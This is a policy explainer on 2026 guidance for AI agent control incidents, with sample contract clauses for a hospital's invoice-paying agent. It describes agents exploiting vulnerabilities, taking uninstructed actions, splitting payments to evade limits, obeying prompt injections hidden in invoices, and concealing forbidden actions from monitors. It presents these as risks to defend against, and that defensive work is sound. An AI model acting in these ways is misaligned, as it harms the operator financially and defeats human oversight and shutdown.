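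"Super intelligence" in these titles means ordinary AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", which also explains the odd wording on the NIST consortium's page.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, is more useful for loss of control. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the measures that ensure human oversight. In March, Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST that its definition of a security incident did not cover such events. The new definition covers them, as well as actions outside computer security, such as unauthorised payments.

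The guide's practices include strict limits on network access, ways to terminate an agent quickly, and drills. It advises organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the three agencies note that it may also apply to those that deploy them.

| Document | Position in autumn 2026 | Is it binding? |
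|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI clause | In effect since 19 October | Yes, on contractors whose contracts include it |
| Defence memo on information and supply chain security | In use | Yes, on contracting officers |
| Guide to control incidents | Published in October | No |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, comments under review | No |
| Control overlays | Concept paper and one outline | No |
| UK code of practice on AI cyber security | Published in January 2025 | Not by itself |

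A British public body that wants a supplier to follow the UK code needs a contract term or a separate purchasing rule that requires it.

### Buying an agent to pay invoices

Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent matches invoices with orders, pays those up to €500 and passes larger ones to a clerk. The seller, a software company, built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The hospital's lawyer starts with a single clause: "The agent shall conform to ETSI EN 304 223 (2025)."

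This is worth having, because the standard covers prompt injection and limits permissions. But it leaves a lot open:

- **Who has each duty.** The standard divides duties between developers and operators. If the hospital runs the agent, it may be the operator, and the duty to keep logs would be its own.
- **What the agent may do.** It should have only the permissions it needs, but nobody has listed them.
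- **Who reads the logs.** Analysing them is only a recommendation.
- **When the hospital hears about a problem.** The standard recommends support during a cyber security incident, and the seller could argue that an agent's own mistake isn't one.
- **Whether the hospital can stop the agent.** Most of the text on human oversight is also only recommended.

The hospital could first name the seller as responsible for the operator's duties, except any the hospital chooses to keep, and then add four clauses.

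**Permissions**

> The agent shall have only the permissions listed in Schedule A. It may pay invoices of up to €500 each and €10,000 in total per day. It shall not be able to change a payee's bank details or its own permissions. Controls outside the model shall enforce these limits.

The daily total limits the harm an agent can do within its permissions. Without this limit, an agent could wrongly pay 2,000 invoices of €500 overnight, costing the hospital €1 million, and break no rule. The daily total caps that loss at €10,000.

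To check the clause, the hospital's IT staff can compare the agent's actual accounts with Schedule A. They can then use a test copy of the payment system to try two cases. In one, an invoice contains hidden instructions to change the bank details. In the other there is no attacker, but the agent could finish its task sooner by splitting a €900 invoice into two payments. The €500 limit alone would not catch the split, so the payment system should also check the total against the original invoice. The staff should repeat the tests whenever the seller changes the model.

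**Logs**

> The seller shall record each action the agent takes, the task it was working on and the model version. The seller shall store the records where the agent cannot alter them, keep them for 24 months and give the hospital access to them at any time. It shall review unexpected actions within one working day.

A hospital can't tell what is missing from the log just by reading it, so it should pick 20 payments from the bank statement and look for each one in the log. It should also try to delete a record using the agent's credentials. To find out whether anybody is reading the records, it should ask for last month's reviews and the names of the people who did them.

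**Incident notice**

> The seller shall notify the hospital within 24 hours of learning that the agent has exceeded, or nearly exceeded, its permissions or instructions, whether or not an attacker was involved. This duty covers relevant incidents at other customers and in tests. The seller shall give seven days' notice before any change that weakens the agent's safeguards.

The wording about attackers matters even for a buyer who borrows from the American guide. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an agent that obeys a malicious prompt as acting on instructions, so their definition of "control incident" excludes it. A contract that used only that definition would not cover hijacked agents, though it would cover agents that act outside their instructions. Including near misses follows the guide, which defines them separately from control incidents.

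This clause is the hardest to check, since a buyer can't easily discover an incident that a seller has kept quiet. The hospital can compare notices with its own logs and run a drill to see whether a report reaches the right person at a weekend. It should also ask to see the seller's contract with the model's developer, because the seller may learn of an incident very late if the developer has no duty to warn it.

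**Shutdown**

> The hospital shall be able to stop the agent at any time without the seller's help. Within five minutes of the hospital stopping it, the agent shall no longer start new actions and its credentials shall no longer work. The seller shall help the hospital identify and, where possible, reverse the agent's actions.

The hospital should test the button that switches off the agent while the agent is processing a large batch of dummy invoices. Someone presses the button, notes the time, and checks that scheduled jobs and any copies of the agent have stopped too. Running this test twice a year would be reasonable. Staff should also process a day's invoices by hand, because a hospital that can't pay its suppliers without the agent will hesitate to switch it off.

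The seller may refuse some of this, especially if it sells the same product to thousands of customers on standard terms. The hospital controls its own payment system, so it can still set the daily limit and cancel the agent's credentials itself, regardless of the contract. It has much less control over whether it is told about incidents elsewhere, so it should focus its bargaining on that.

None of the four clauses requires anyone to check whether the agent would conceal its actions. A hospital can't test this itself, but it could ask the seller for the developer's results on how often monitors catch an agent that has been told to hide forbidden actions. Many sellers won't have these results, but if enough customers ask, developers will have a commercial reason to produce them, and standards committees could then use them.
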